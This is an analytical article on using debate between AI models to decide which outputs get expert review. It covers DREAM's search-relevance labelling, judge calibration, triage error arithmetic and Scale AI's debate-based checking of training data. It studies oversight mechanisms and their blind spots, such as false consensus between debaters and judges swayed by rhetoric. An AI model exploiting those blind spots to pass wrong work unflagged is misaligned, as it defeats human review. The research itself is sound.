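# Using AI Debate to Decide Which Model Outputs Need Expert Review

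## How a debate can decide what an expert sees

In AI debate, two or more AI models argue over an answer while a judge, either a person or another model, reads the exchange and gives a verdict. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise models on questions too hard for the supervisor to answer alone. Debate can also help decide which outputs experts review. A laboratory or company often has thousands of model outputs to check and only a handful of people qualified to check them. It can have two models argue over each output, send an expert the ones that stay in dispute or leave the judge unsure, and accept the rest without expert review. This triage saves expert time but risks letting wrong outputs through.

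### Slow experts and fallible judges

Expert review is slow even when the experts are good and well organised. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work tasks from 44 occupations and had professionals rank each model's work against a human's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Grading a single model took nine comparisons (three attempts, three graders each) on each of 220 tasks, for a total of 1,980, or roughly a working year for one person. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, calculates that if an expert reviews every draft, the work can go at most about 3.7 times faster, even with a model that writes instantly, because an expert needs 404 minutes to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review a draft.

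Model judges are the obvious substitute for experts, since they cost almost nothing. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested several of them on the same 5,003 human-labeled grading decisions. A classifier called Jev graded them all for about six cents, and the most expensive of the three language models in the main runs cost about 20 dollars. But on the two sets with plain yes-or-no criteria, one of chemistry answers and one of chatbots' health advice, the judges matched the human label only 70% to 81% of the time. Adding a second judge helps less than it would if the judges' errors were independent. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the roughly 50% expected from independent errors.

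*RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares model judges with expert graders of mathematics, describes judges that grade leniently when a solution has a plausible path or a correct final answer. In two of its worked cases, the judge identified the student's key error and still gave too many marks. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. They still do not consider it a full substitute for human graders.

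So most outputs will go to models and a few to experts, and the value of the arrangement depends on which few.

### The original game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who would never have thought of the passport can still follow this exchange, without hearing every other argument about beaches and weather.

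The scheme rests on an empirical claim by Irving and colleagues that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They meant debate mainly as a way to train models, which can simply answer once training is over. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes this use from oversight at inference time, which means catching a model's false statements as it makes them. Triage is a form of inference-time oversight. Irving and colleagues' argument for honesty concerns debaters that have trained against each other until neither can improve, so it does not apply to a system that merely prompts an existing model to argue.

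Irving and colleagues also expected human time to be scarce, so they proposed training a model to predict the human's verdict and letting it judge most of the debates. Triage still uses human verdicts, but only for selected cases.

### From output to verdict

A labelling system called DREAM shows the whole loop in a simple form. Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, built it to decide whether a passage of text supports the answer to a search query. It works like this:

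1. A query and a passage arrive, and the system needs a label, relevant or not relevant.
2. One copy of a language model starts from the position that the passage is relevant, and another copy from the position that it is not. Each reads the other's argument, picks out evidence from the passage and gives a new label, which may differ from its starting position.
3. If the two labels match after a round, the debate ends and the system accepts that label. If they still differ after two rounds, the system flags the item.
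4. A person reads the flagged item along with the debaters' final arguments and decides the label.

The loop is the same when the item is a piece of code, an exam answer or a user's post instead of a passage. An item without a flag is always accepted with the label the models gave it.

### Disagreement between debaters, doubt in the judge

DREAM can use disagreement to flag items for expert review because its debaters can change their answers. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) describes an early debate of this open-ended kind. Several copies of a model answer a question separately, read and criticise one another's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. They converge on some items but not others, and an item on which two models still differ after reading each other's arguments is plausibly harder than one they settled at once.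 However, models can also reach a false consensus, meaning agreement on a wrong answer, because one defers to the other or both share a misconception from the start, and disagreement can't flag these items.

When debaters are assigned sides, their disagreement can't show which outputs need expert review. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue over hard questions about science-fiction stories. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a wrong one, and the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story. Debaters assigned to opposite answers still disagree at the end of every debate. Irving and colleagues' game has a similar feature, since a debater who switches arguments loses. Because the debaters disagree on every item, only the judge's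 uncertainty can separate the easy items from the hard ones.

Judges might overstate their confidence, so Michael and colleagues used a scoring rule that rewards honesty. After every round, judges stated a probability for each answer. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Ignoring that penalty, a judge who says 50% scores −1 either way, while one who says 95% scores about −0.07 if right and about −4.3 if wrong. Judges therefore do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. The researchers hoped that a judge who could not make sense of a debate would then end up uncertain, and the method would "fail gracefully".

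A triage system would set a threshold on the judge's probability, for instance by sending an expert every verdict that the judge gives with less than 95% confidence. Michael and colleagues did not run triage, but their figures allow a rough check. Their judges were right in 84% of the human debates, and in 88% of those where they stated 95% confidence or more. Accepting only the confident verdicts would therefore have reduced the error rate among accepted verdicts from 16% to 12%, whereas the stated confidence implies 5% or less. The judges were poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence did not match their accuracy, in the range where a triage system would stop checking. Some systems instead set their threshold from past cases with known answers.

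Persuasive style is another problem for any flag that relies on a judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about the culprit in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side to use a rhetorical device: extra length, jargon, a logical fallacy, or an early framing meant to anchor the reader. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Verdicts moved toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only rewritings that had swayed at least one of six models in a pretest, so the figure may not hold for typical rhetoric. Their main measure was which suspect the judges chose, which does not show whether a swayed judge would have felt unsure enough to raise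 a flag.

### The arithmetic of triage

Suppose that a share *e* of all outputs is wrong. This is the base error rate. The system flags a share *q* of all outputs, the escalation rate, and the flagged items include a share *r* of all the wrong ones, the flag recall. Out of *N* outputs, *eN* are wrong and the flag catches *reN* of those. That leaves *e*(1 − *r*)*N* wrong items among the (1 − *q*)*N* that the system accepts. The share of accepted items that are wrong, the unflagged error rate, is therefore

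$$\text{unflagged error rate} = \frac{e(1-r)}{1-q}$$

Machine-learning researchers study this problem as selective classification, in which a model may decline to answer. They call 1 − *q* coverage, and the unflagged error rate is one case of selective risk. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) explains that rejecting more items can lower the risk but also lowers coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, a term that suits the errors triage misses.

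Flag precision is the share of flagged items that are wrong, and it equals *er*/*q*. When precision is low, the expert spends most of their time confirming that the model was right.

The cost is simple, because every item needs a debate and only the flagged ones need an expert:

$$\text{cost per item} = c_{\text{debate}} + q \cdot c_{\text{expert}}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. The debates flag 150 items, of which 60 are wrong. So *e* is 10%, *q* is 15%, *r* is 60% and the precision is 40%. An expert needs 30 minutes per item. The table compares the debate flag with three other ways to use the experts, assuming that an expert always recognises a wrong item.

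| Who sees what | Expert hours | Wrong items caught | Wrong items accepted | Error rate among accepted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts see nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Experts see 150 items at random | 75 | about 15 | about 85 | about 10% |
| Experts see the 150 flagged items | 75 | 60 | 40 | 4.7% |
| Experts see everything | 500 | 100 | 0 | none accepted unseen |

Reviewing only the flagged items saves 425 of the 500 expert hours and lets 40 errors through among the 850 accepted items. If an expert hour costs 100 dollars and a debate costs 50 cents, triage costs 8 dollars per item (0.50 + 0.15 × 50), compared with 50 dollars for full review. At prices like these, nearly all of the cost of triage comes from expert review of the flagged items, so it depends mostly on *q*, the share of items flagged.

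Whether 40 missed errors are acceptable depends on how much damage each one does. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a study of when models hand decisions to people, weighs the risk of an error from accepting a single item against paying for the labour of escalating it. The same reasoning applies to the whole batch. With the flag, experts spend 75 hours to find 60 errors, or an hour and a quarter per error. Reviewing the other 850 items would take 425 hours and find 40 more, at more than ten and a half hours each. If a missed error does less damage than that much expert work is worth, the team should review only the flagged items. If the outputs are drug doses, the team should probably review the rest as well.

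The formula assumes that experts catch every wrong item they review, which makes every row of the table that includes expert review look better than it should. If experts miss some of those items, more errors remain than the formula predicts. Patwardhan and colleagues' graders agreed with one another on only 71% of their comparisons, though the work they graded was a matter of taste as well as correctness.

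### Why a low escalation rate proves nothing

A low escalation rate is easy to get. Two debaters that always agree produce an escalation rate of zero and catch no errors, so the formula returns the base error rate *e*. A less extreme system might flag 20 of the 1,000 outputs, five of them wrong. Its experts would spend ten hours instead of 500, but 95 of the 980 accepted outputs (9.7%) would be wrong.

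In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven model judges vote on whether pieces of code were correct, then read one another's verdicts and reasoning and vote again. Among the items Shu could track through every round, one round of debate raised the share of unanimous votes from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. If every item with a split vote had been sent to an expert, the debate would have cut the share sent from about 60% to about 5%, even though the judges made nearly as many wrong decisions as before.

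Ban and colleagues point out that a system can also raise its accuracy on the items it keeps simply by escalating most items. Neither the escalation rate nor the accuracy on accepted items means much without the other, so a fair test compares methods at the same escalation rate on the same items. The test also needs correct labels for the unflagged items. These are available in an experiment, but the operators of a working system have to estimate the missed errors, for example by having experts review a random sample of unflagged items.

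Older debate experiments are little help in choosing a baseline for triage. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges were 84% accurate with debate and 74% accurate with consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that this is a weak baseline, since beating it only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half of the time. The comparison also doesn't test triage, where debate should be compared with other ways of choosing which items an expert sees. Three of these are easy enough to run that a test should include them.

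If experts review a random share *q* of the items, they catch about the same share of the errors, so *r* is about equal to *q* and the unflagged error rate stays at about *e*. A flag is therefore useful only if *r* is larger than *q* or, equivalently, if its precision is higher than the base error rate. In the example, *r* is four times *q* because the flag finds 60 errors, while a random sample of the same size would find about 15.

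The next alternative to debate is to ask a single model how confident it is, which takes much less computation. How well this works depends a great deal on the model and the task, so debate has to be compared with it afresh for each combination. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested it on 500 imaginary three-sided dice. A model read a description of each die, predicted how 100 rolls would fall, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Its confidence averaged 90.9 when the description contained no information about the die's bias and 0.4 when the description gave a weak hint, though the predictions were about equally bad. With strong descriptions, the predictions were nearly perfect, but confidence averaged 14.8. Choosing the low-confidence dice for extra labels did no better than choosing at random. Rao and Callison-Burch, however, found that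 Jev's confidence did rank its errors on six of the seven sets with graded scales.

Lail's other experiment suggests that an elaborate method may do no better than a simple one. It used sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people, to compare ways of choosing which pairs most needed more labels. A statistical rule that estimated how much of the model's uncertainty came from a lack of information removed 83% more error than ranking the pairs by the model's total uncertainty. Picking the pairs with the fewest labels so far did about as well as the statistical rule.

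The last alternative to debate is a plain vote, in which several models answer separately and the majority wins. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared voting with debate among five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote averaged 76.9% accuracy and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate did better on some individual benchmarks. They explain the results with a mathematical model in which each debater keeps a tally of belief in each possible answer and adds its peers' answers to that tally after every round. Under that rule, a round of debate can change a debater's beliefs, but its expected belief in the correct answer stays the same.

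That result depends on its assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents it alongside a competing proof that debate can beat a majority vote under different conditions. Debate also beat a vote in *MADIAVE* (2025), a study of inferring product attributes that a listing leaves implicit. With ten model calls each, debate reached 87.9% accuracy and voting 86.7%, compared with 85.7% for a single answer.

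All of these figures measure the accuracy of the final answer. For triage, we need to know whether debate catches more of the errors than a simpler flag, how evenly a vote splits, when both send the expert the same number of items. The split can be quite informative. Before Shu's seven judges had seen one another's verdicts, their majority was right on 65.3% of the items where they divided four to three, and on 85.5% of the rest.

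## Search-relevance labels, where lasting disagreement goes to a human

Researchers compare search systems on benchmarks, which are sets of queries with labels marking the passages that answer them. A large collection holds far more passages than people can label, and the scoring treats unlabelled passages as irrelevant, so a system gets no credit for finding a good passage that nobody had labelled. Ban and colleagues call these missing labels "holes" and built DREAM to fill them. DREAM flags an item only when its debaters keep disagreeing, and people settle every flagged item, so the study tests debate triage directly.

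### Two copies of one model

Each item has a query, its known answers and a passage. The debaters decide whether the passage fully supports at least one answer. Both are copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in late 2024.

In round one, each copy sees only two one-line stances, its own and its opponent's, on whether the passage contains a complete answer. It then works through eight guidelines, including that a shared word doesn't count as support and that a specific example can't justify a general definition. The copy quotes its evidence, explains its reasoning in up to 100 words and answers yes or no. The copies don't read each other's reasoning until round two.

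When Ban and colleagues ran DREAM on 116,622 passages, the copies agreed in round one on 104,438 (90%), so those passages never reached round two. For them, the procedure is closer to a consistency check than to a debate, because the same model answers the same question twice, once pushed toward yes and once toward no, and DREAM accepts the answer if it is the same both times.

### The 700-item test

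To measure accuracy, Ban and colleagues sampled 700 queries, 100 from each of seven collections of web searches, encyclopedia questions and forum posts, with one retrieved passage per query. Seven graduate-level specialists in language processing set the true labels. They did five practice items first and earned $15 an hour, and a senior researcher checked a random subset of their work. They judged 212 passages relevant and 488 irrelevant.

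Crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, settled the flagged items. They had passed an English test and earned $7.50 an hour. Three of them labelled each item, and the majority label was used. The study therefore saved the time of low-paid reviewers on a task that most careful readers can do. It provides little evidence about disputes that only a scarce expert could settle.

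Because irrelevant passages outnumber relevant ones, a system that called everything irrelevant would be right 70% of the time. Ban and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the share of relevant passages labelled correctly and the share of irrelevant passages labelled correctly:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{recall}_{\text{relevant}} + \text{recall}_{\text{irrelevant}}\right)$$

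A system that always answered "irrelevant" would score 50%. The table compares DREAM with a single Llama judge and with LARA, which uses a model's confidence to flag items. The accuracy figures cover accepted items only. The last column converts the two recalls into an ordinary error rate, assuming accepted items have the same mix of relevant and irrelevant passages as the whole test.

| Method | Escalation rate | Recall, irrelevant | Recall, relevant | Balanced accuracy | Approximate unflagged error rate |
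|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0% | 50.2% | 97.5% | 73.9% | 35% |
| LARA | 3.5% | 74.5% | 89.6% | 82.1% | 21% |
| LARA | 25% | 80.2% | 95.3% | 87.8% | 15% |
| LARA | 50% | 94.1% | 98.4% | 96.3% | 5% |
| DREAM | 3.5% | 91.9% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 6% |

At the same escalation rate, DREAM is far more accurate than LARA, which matches its accuracy only when people label half of the items. Crowd workers who labelled all 700 items scored 93.8%, while DREAM with crowd workers labelling only its flagged items scored 95.1% over the whole set. The difference is about 11 errors, which could easily be chance.

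LARA at 50% still leaves fewer errors in total, roughly 16 compared with DREAM's 41, because it accepts only half as many items. Avoiding those 25 errors takes 325 extra reviews, or 13 per error. That isn't worthwhile for most search benchmarks, though it might be for medical records.

### How much the flag contributed

DREAM could beat the other methods because it labels passages better, chooses better items for review, or both. Ban and colleagues helped separate these explanations by having another copy of Llama, instead of people, decide the disputed items. Balanced accuracy over all 700 items was 93.3%, with about 56 errors, compared with 95.1% and about 43 errors when crowd workers decided them.

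Around 25 human reviews removed about 12 errors, so flag precision was about 50%. Reviewing 25 items at random would have found about two errors, so disagreement is a good guide to where errors are. But flag recall was only a little over 20%, because nearly four-fifths of the errors were on items where the two copies agreed.

In the same version, with the model adjudicator deciding whatever was left over, a second round of debate raised balanced accuracy from 90.0% to 93.3%, and a third left it at 93.2%. *TRAE* (2026), a system for labelling text on environmental, social and governance matters, has agents label each item separately and sends only the uncertain ones to debate. On those items, a model judge that had read the debate agreed with experts more often than a majority vote did, at every threshold tested. Both results suggest reserving debate for items that an initial vote fails to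 settle.

### Was the comparison with LARA fair?

LARA comes from Takehi and Sakai (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*. It starts from the probabilities that a single model gives to each possible label. The obvious approach is to send people the items on which the top two labels are closest, but a model's probabilities are often biased, so LARA corrects them as it goes. After each human label it updates a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that here predicts the true label from the model's stated probability. It then picks the item with the smallest corrected margin

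$$m = p(y=k \mid \pi) - p(y=s \mid \pi)$$

where π is the model's own set of probabilities, *k* is the most likely label after correction and *s* the second most likely. Suppose people reject half of the passages that the model had called 90% likely to be relevant. The margin for such passages falls to about zero, and LARA starts sending them for review. Once the human budget runs out, the corrected probabilities label everything else.

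The correction needs human labels to learn from. Takehi and Sakai tested LARA on collections of about 60,000 to 311,000 items, where even their smallest budget, one item in 512, supplied more than 100 labels. With a budget of 3.5% of 700 items, LARA had about 25.

The correction also made a large difference in their results. On one collection of about 87,000 items, they ranked search systems using the model's labels and compared the order with the one from full human labelling. The agreement was 0.788, where 1 means an identical order. When people labelled one item in eight, LARA raised it to 0.925, while choosing items by the uncorrected probabilities raised it only to 0.847.

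The prompts also differed. Ban and colleagues gave the debaters eight guidelines and room to reason, but gave LARA and the single judge short prompts and told the single judge to answer without explanation. Prompts can matter a lot here. On that same collection of 87,000 items, a different prompt raised Takehi and Sakai's model-only result from 0.788 to 0.871, though on another collection their plainest prompt did best.

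The choice of test items is a less visible problem. Before any debate, Ban and colleagues had three models screen the retrieved passages and discarded those that all three called irrelevant. One of the three was Llama 3.3 70B, with the same prompt that the single judge later used. The 700 test items belong to the resulting benchmark, so they appear to come from the passages that the screen kept. If so, the screen had already removed many of the irrelevant passages that the single judge would have labelled correctly. Its 50.2% on irrelevant passages would then reflect mainly the harder ones, and the same selection would also lower the score of LARA, which used the same model.

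Newer single judges may also be harder to beat. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a judge built on Anthropic's Sonnet differed from the official human grade by two or more points on a four-point scale for at most 7.7% of passages. That measure doesn't count one-point differences, so it can't be compared directly with DREAM's figures.

For these reasons, it is hard to attribute the 13-point gap between DREAM and LARA to the use of disagreement as a flag. A cleaner test would give one copy of Llama the debaters' guidelines and flag the 25 items on which it was least confident.

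Separate evidence suggests that a model's confidence is a poor guide to errors in this kind of labelling. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models on two sets of human-graded passages. In every case, the model's average confidence differed by less than four percentage points between wrongly accepting an irrelevant passage and rightly accepting a relevant one. The researchers also asked each model to choose the better of two passages, then repeated the question with the order swapped. The two answers conflicted on 24% to 45% of pairs, and on about three-quarters of those the models were more than 95% confident both times. When the two answers matched, they were right 85% to 93% of the time.

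A contradiction between two runs of one model therefore revealed uncertainty that the model's confidence did not reflect. This supports DREAM's use of disagreement as its flag, although finding the contradiction did not require a debate.

### The errors that passed unflagged

Ban and colleagues tested whether more debate would expose a false consensus by taking 651 items on which the copies had agreed in round one and continuing the debate to round five. The share of agreements that were wrong fell from 5.0% after round one to 3.9% after round two, then rose to 5.0% in round three and 5.1% in rounds four and five. The later rounds pushed ambiguous items toward a wrong verdict of "irrelevant".

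DREAM stops at the first agreement, so the 5.0% figure applies to it. Reaching 3.9% would require a compulsory second round, after which 23 of the 651 pairs no longer agreed. Sending those 23 to people would roughly double the number of reviews.

The overall unflagged error rate, calculated from the recalls, is about 6%, a little higher than 5.0%. This may be because the 651 items exclude those on which the copies agreed only in round two. The two figures would be consistent if about a third of these late agreements were wrong. A cautious operator could also send such items to a reviewer.

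Nearly all of DREAM's errors were irrelevant passages accepted as relevant. It accepted 8.1% of irrelevant passages (about 38) and rejected 1.6% of relevant ones (about three). Yu and colleagues found the same tendency in their four models, which rated passages too high in 19% to 45% of yes-or-no judgements and too low in 2% to 11%. When both debaters lean toward "relevant", they can agree to accept a passage that is close to relevant but isn't, and the passage is not flagged for human review.

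*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* tests programs as a replacement for model judges, and these programs err in the opposite direction, grading passages too low. Without human labels to learn from, they gave the lowest grade to more than a quarter of the passages that human assessors had given the highest.

Swapping the stances is another way to look for hidden errors. Ban and colleagues reran the debates with the irrelevant side going first and compared the labels on 676 items where the copies had agreed both times. The label changed on 22 of them, in both directions, and they concluded that the order has no detectable effect. The flips are still useful for triage because one of the two labels must be wrong. Running every debate twice and flagging the flips would add about three percentage points to the escalation rate, and roughly half of the extra flags would mark errors in the original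 run.

The swap figures also raise doubt about the published accuracy. In the original order, the debaters called 269 of the 676 passages relevant, but the specialists had found only 212 relevant passages among all 700. If these are the same items, at least 57 labels were wrong, an error rate of more than 8%, whereas the recalls imply about 41 errors.

### From 700 items to 116,622

Ban and colleagues then used DREAM to build BRIDGE, a repaired version of the seven collections. For each of 3,657 queries, they gathered the top ten passages from each of 25 search systems, for a total of 296,053 candidates. The three-model screen removed 61%, and DREAM labelled the rest. The debaters agreed on 112,566 items within two rounds, and crowd workers decided the remaining 4,056.

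The share of passages flagged for human review varied by subject. It was 1.3% for Natural Questions, where answers average two words, and 4.4% for the science forums. A short name or date is easy to find in a passage, but a passage may contain only part of an explanation.

BRIDGE has no published count of wrong labels, but the number can be extrapolated from the test. If 3.9% to 5% of the 112,566 automatic labels are wrong, BRIDGE contains roughly 4,400 to 5,600 unflagged errors, more than the 4,056 items that people looked at. At the 6% rate, there would be nearly 7,000. These figures exclude mistakes made by the initial screen.

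Passages wrongly accepted as relevant would make BRIDGE reward search systems for finding near misses. The project added 29,824 passages as relevant, more than four times the 6,976 in the original benchmarks. If nine in ten errors are wrongly accepted passages, as in the test, even the lower range implies that about 14% to 17% of the additions don't belong. After the repair, 20 of the 25 systems changed places in the ranking, and some of that movement could come from false additions.

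Ban and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the repair helped. For each query, they checked whether the search found a relevant passage and whether a model answered correctly from the retrieved text. These two outcomes matched on 70% of queries before the repair and 84% after. The original benchmarks clearly missed many good passages. But wrongly labeling a passage as relevant can also improve the match, because a failed search then counts as successful on a query the model answered correctly anyway.

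A random audit would answer the question more directly. If specialists checked 1,000 automatic labels and the true error rate were near 5%, the estimated rate would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. At 15 dollars an hour and a generous two minutes per label, their time would cost about 500 dollars.

### What it cost

Ban and colleagues put the cost of a human label at 0.10 dollars and the cost of a DREAM debate at 0.00047 dollars, and describe DREAM as 200 times cheaper. That comparison leaves out the people who settle the flagged items. Adding them gives

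$$0.00047 + 0.035 \times 0.10 \approx 0.004 \text{ dollars per item}$$

which is a saving of about 25-fold. BRIDGE supports the lower figure. Its human labels cost about 506 dollars and, at the quoted price, its debates would have cost about 55. Human labels for all 116,622 passages would have cost about 11,700 dollars, or 21 times as much.

Cheaper models would hardly increase the saving. With 3.5% of items going to people, it can't exceed about 29-fold (1/0.035), even if the debates are free. A debate costs seven times as much as a single judgement, but the difference is trivial next to the cost of a human label. Doubling the number of debates to catch flipped labels would add $0.0005 per item, and the extra reviews would add about $0.003.

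### Changing the debaters

The choice of debaters affected both how many items were escalated and how accurate the accepted labels were, so escalation rates alone are not enough to choose a pair. Two copies of Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, disagreed on only 2.6% of items, fewer than the Llama pair, but were less accurate on the items they accepted, with a balanced accuracy of 89.0%. They lean toward "irrelevant" and missed 17.2% of the relevant passages.

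Pairing one Llama with one Qwen partly cancelled their biases. Disagreement rose to about 6.5%, and balanced accuracy was 92.3% or 93.7%, depending on which model started from which side. Ban and colleagues conclude that mixing models helps only when all of them are strong.

When four Llama debaters all had to agree, 11.2% of items went to human reviewers and balanced accuracy fell to 94.3%. With two Llama and two Qwen debaters, 13.0% went to reviewers and balanced accuracy was 94.7%. The additional reviews brought no improvement by the measure that Ban and colleagues use.

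Larger groups look better in a simple count of errors. The four Llamas wrongly accepted only 2.8% of irrelevant passages, down from 8.1%, but missed 8.6% of relevant ones, up from 1.6%. Because the test has more than twice as many irrelevant passages as relevant ones, the approximate unflagged error rate falls from 6.1% to 4.6%. This reduces accepted errors from about 41 to 28 but requires about 54 more reviews, or about four per error avoided. Whether four debaters are worth using depends on which mistake does more damage, and they might have been the better choice for BRIDGE, where the concern is false additions.

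Raising the temperature, which makes a model's wording more varied, didn't help. At a temperature of 0.6, the pair escalated 3.8% of items and balanced accuracy fell to 93.1%. The copies wrote longer explanations and shifted toward the label "irrelevant".

### Reviewers who read the debate

Crowd workers received each flagged item with both debaters' final reasoning and quoted evidence. To test whether this helped, Ban and colleagues had workers label disputed items with and without the debate. With the debate, balanced accuracy rose from 87.3% to 92.0%, and workers did better on both relevant and irrelevant passages. Agreement among workers also rose, from 0.50 to 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

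Other attempts to help labellers with AI have been less successful. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes experiments in which a model filtered passages for human assessors or suggested labels for them to edit, with no obvious benefit over having the model do all the labelling. People can also defer too much to AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people checking AI-made labels, those who viewed AI more favourably left more of its mistakes uncorrected. People also made fewer corrections when they had to replace the labels they rejected with the right ones.

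DREAM's reviewers, by contrast, read two conflicting arguments and could not simply accept the machine's answer, which may be why the debate helped them. But the specialists who set the true labels for the 700-item test had also read arguments for both sides, written by a smaller Llama model. If the comparison used labels made in the same way, some of the apparent gain could come from reviewers and specialists finding the same arguments persuasive. Scoring the reviewers against specialists who had seen only the query, the answers and the passage would rule this out.

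## Company pipelines at Scale AI and JPMorgan

DREAM sent its disputed items to crowd workers. Scale AI's reviewers need doctorates and cost far more, because the training data it sells to AI developers includes PhD-level problems with worked answers. In July 2025, Scale AI announced that it was using AI agents to check this data, and its system is built on debate. The bank JPMorgan Chase also combines several models in its operations, to label customers' messages, but does not use debate.

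### Solve, then debate

An answer passes through several rounds before Scale AI delivers it:

1. An expert solves the problem and writes up an answer.
2. A second expert solves the same problem without seeing the first answer.
3. If the two answers differ, the experts discuss the problem until they agree.
4. The debate system checks the answer.
5. Another expert does a final review.

In the fourth step, two models solve the problem independently. They debate if they disagree with each other or with the proposed answer, and a third model judges whether that answer and its reasoning are correct.

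Agreement is more informative when the models solve the problem first. Two copies of a model that guess on DREAM's yes-or-no question will often agree, but two models solving an open-ended problem are unlikely to reach an expert's wrong answer by luck. They can still make the same mistake as the expert for the same reason.

The weakness of this design is that the models often can't solve the problem. Scale AI notes that the best score at the time on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was below 30%. On such questions, both models would match a correct expert answer less than 30% of the time, so more than 70% of correct answers would go to a debate between two models that may both be wrong.

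The final expert still reviews the data, so the system adds a check without removing one. It would become triage if the expert saw only the flagged items.

### What the figures measure

| Result | What was measured | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 23% to 82% | Share of wrong answers detected, single model compared with debate | Private test set of over 500 problems |
| Up 29 percentage points | Average rise in the share of correct answers wrongly flagged | Test sets |
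| 9% to 1% | Share of items flagged by the final human reviewer | Production work |

For the private set, Scale AI used open models that it can run on its own servers. Magistral Small 24B and Qwen 3 32B debated, and a model with 8 billion parameters judged. On two public sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 debated, and OpenAI's o3 judged. Detection rose by up to 67 points with the open models and up to 35 with the closed ones. The company suggests that weaker models benefit more from working together, but the two groups faced different problems, which could also explain the difference.

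The baseline was one call to one model at its maximum reasoning budget. The debate used three models and at least two independent attempts at each problem. Comparing the debate with a plain vote among the same three models would show how much of the gain came from the arguing.

Every test set was built so that half its answers were wrong. For the public sets, the company had models write plausible wrong answers. The wrong answers in the private set came from the company's own contributors, and the final human reviewers had labelled them as wrong. These mistakes are realistic, but the 82% covers only mistakes that a human reviewer can find. If the reviewer missed a mistake, the test counts that answer as correct and would penalize a debate that caught the mistake for raising a false flag.

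The same problem affects the public questions. Humanity's Last Exam is partly a Scale AI product, since *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) lists the company as an organiser alongside the Center for AI Safety. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the exam's 2,500 questions, verifying 668 as they stood, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Many of the flaws were in the explanations, but some official answers were wrong. One question asked how often, in speculative decoding, a target model accepts the words a draft model proposes when both are the same model. The official answer was "less than 1", but the correct answer is exactly 1. Two debaters who solved this correctly would have received a false flag, so some of the 29-point rise may be real catches.

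The production figure is the most relevant to Scale AI's customers. If 9% of items are wrong, debate catches 82% of those, and someone corrects them, 1.6% of items will still have errors, which is close to the reported 1%. But the 1% includes only errors that the final reviewers flagged. They may have missed others, and they may have read less carefully if they knew that the models had already approved an answer.

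Scale AI also used the debate's output to give experts hints while they worked, without ever including the answer. Only 15% of contributors engaged with the hints, and 87% of those changed a wrong answer to the right one. The hints could save a second expert's time, but the 87% figure covers only people who chose to engage, and the rest might have benefited less.

The models in these tests are now old. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, at 55.5%. Stronger models should solve more problems outright and raise fewer false flags. They should also gain less from debate, compared with using a single model, if the company is right that weaker models gain more.

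### Why the base rate matters

A test set that is half wrong makes any flag look precise. Suppose that Scale AI used its debates for triage on 1,000 items, 9% of them wrong. Debate catches 82% of the wrong items and falsely flags 30% of the correct ones. The 30% is an assumption, because a rise of 29 points does not give the level. The number of items sent to review is then

$$0.82 \times 90 + 0.30 \times 910 \approx 74 + 273 = 347$$

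Of these 347 items, 74 are wrong, as are 16 of the 653 accepted items. The table shows the results for the same two rates at other base rates.

| Share of items wrong | Sent to review | Wrong items among them | Flag precision | Errors that pass | Unflagged error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 560 | 410 | 73% | 90 | 20% |
| 9% | 347 | 74 | 21% | 16 | 2.5% |
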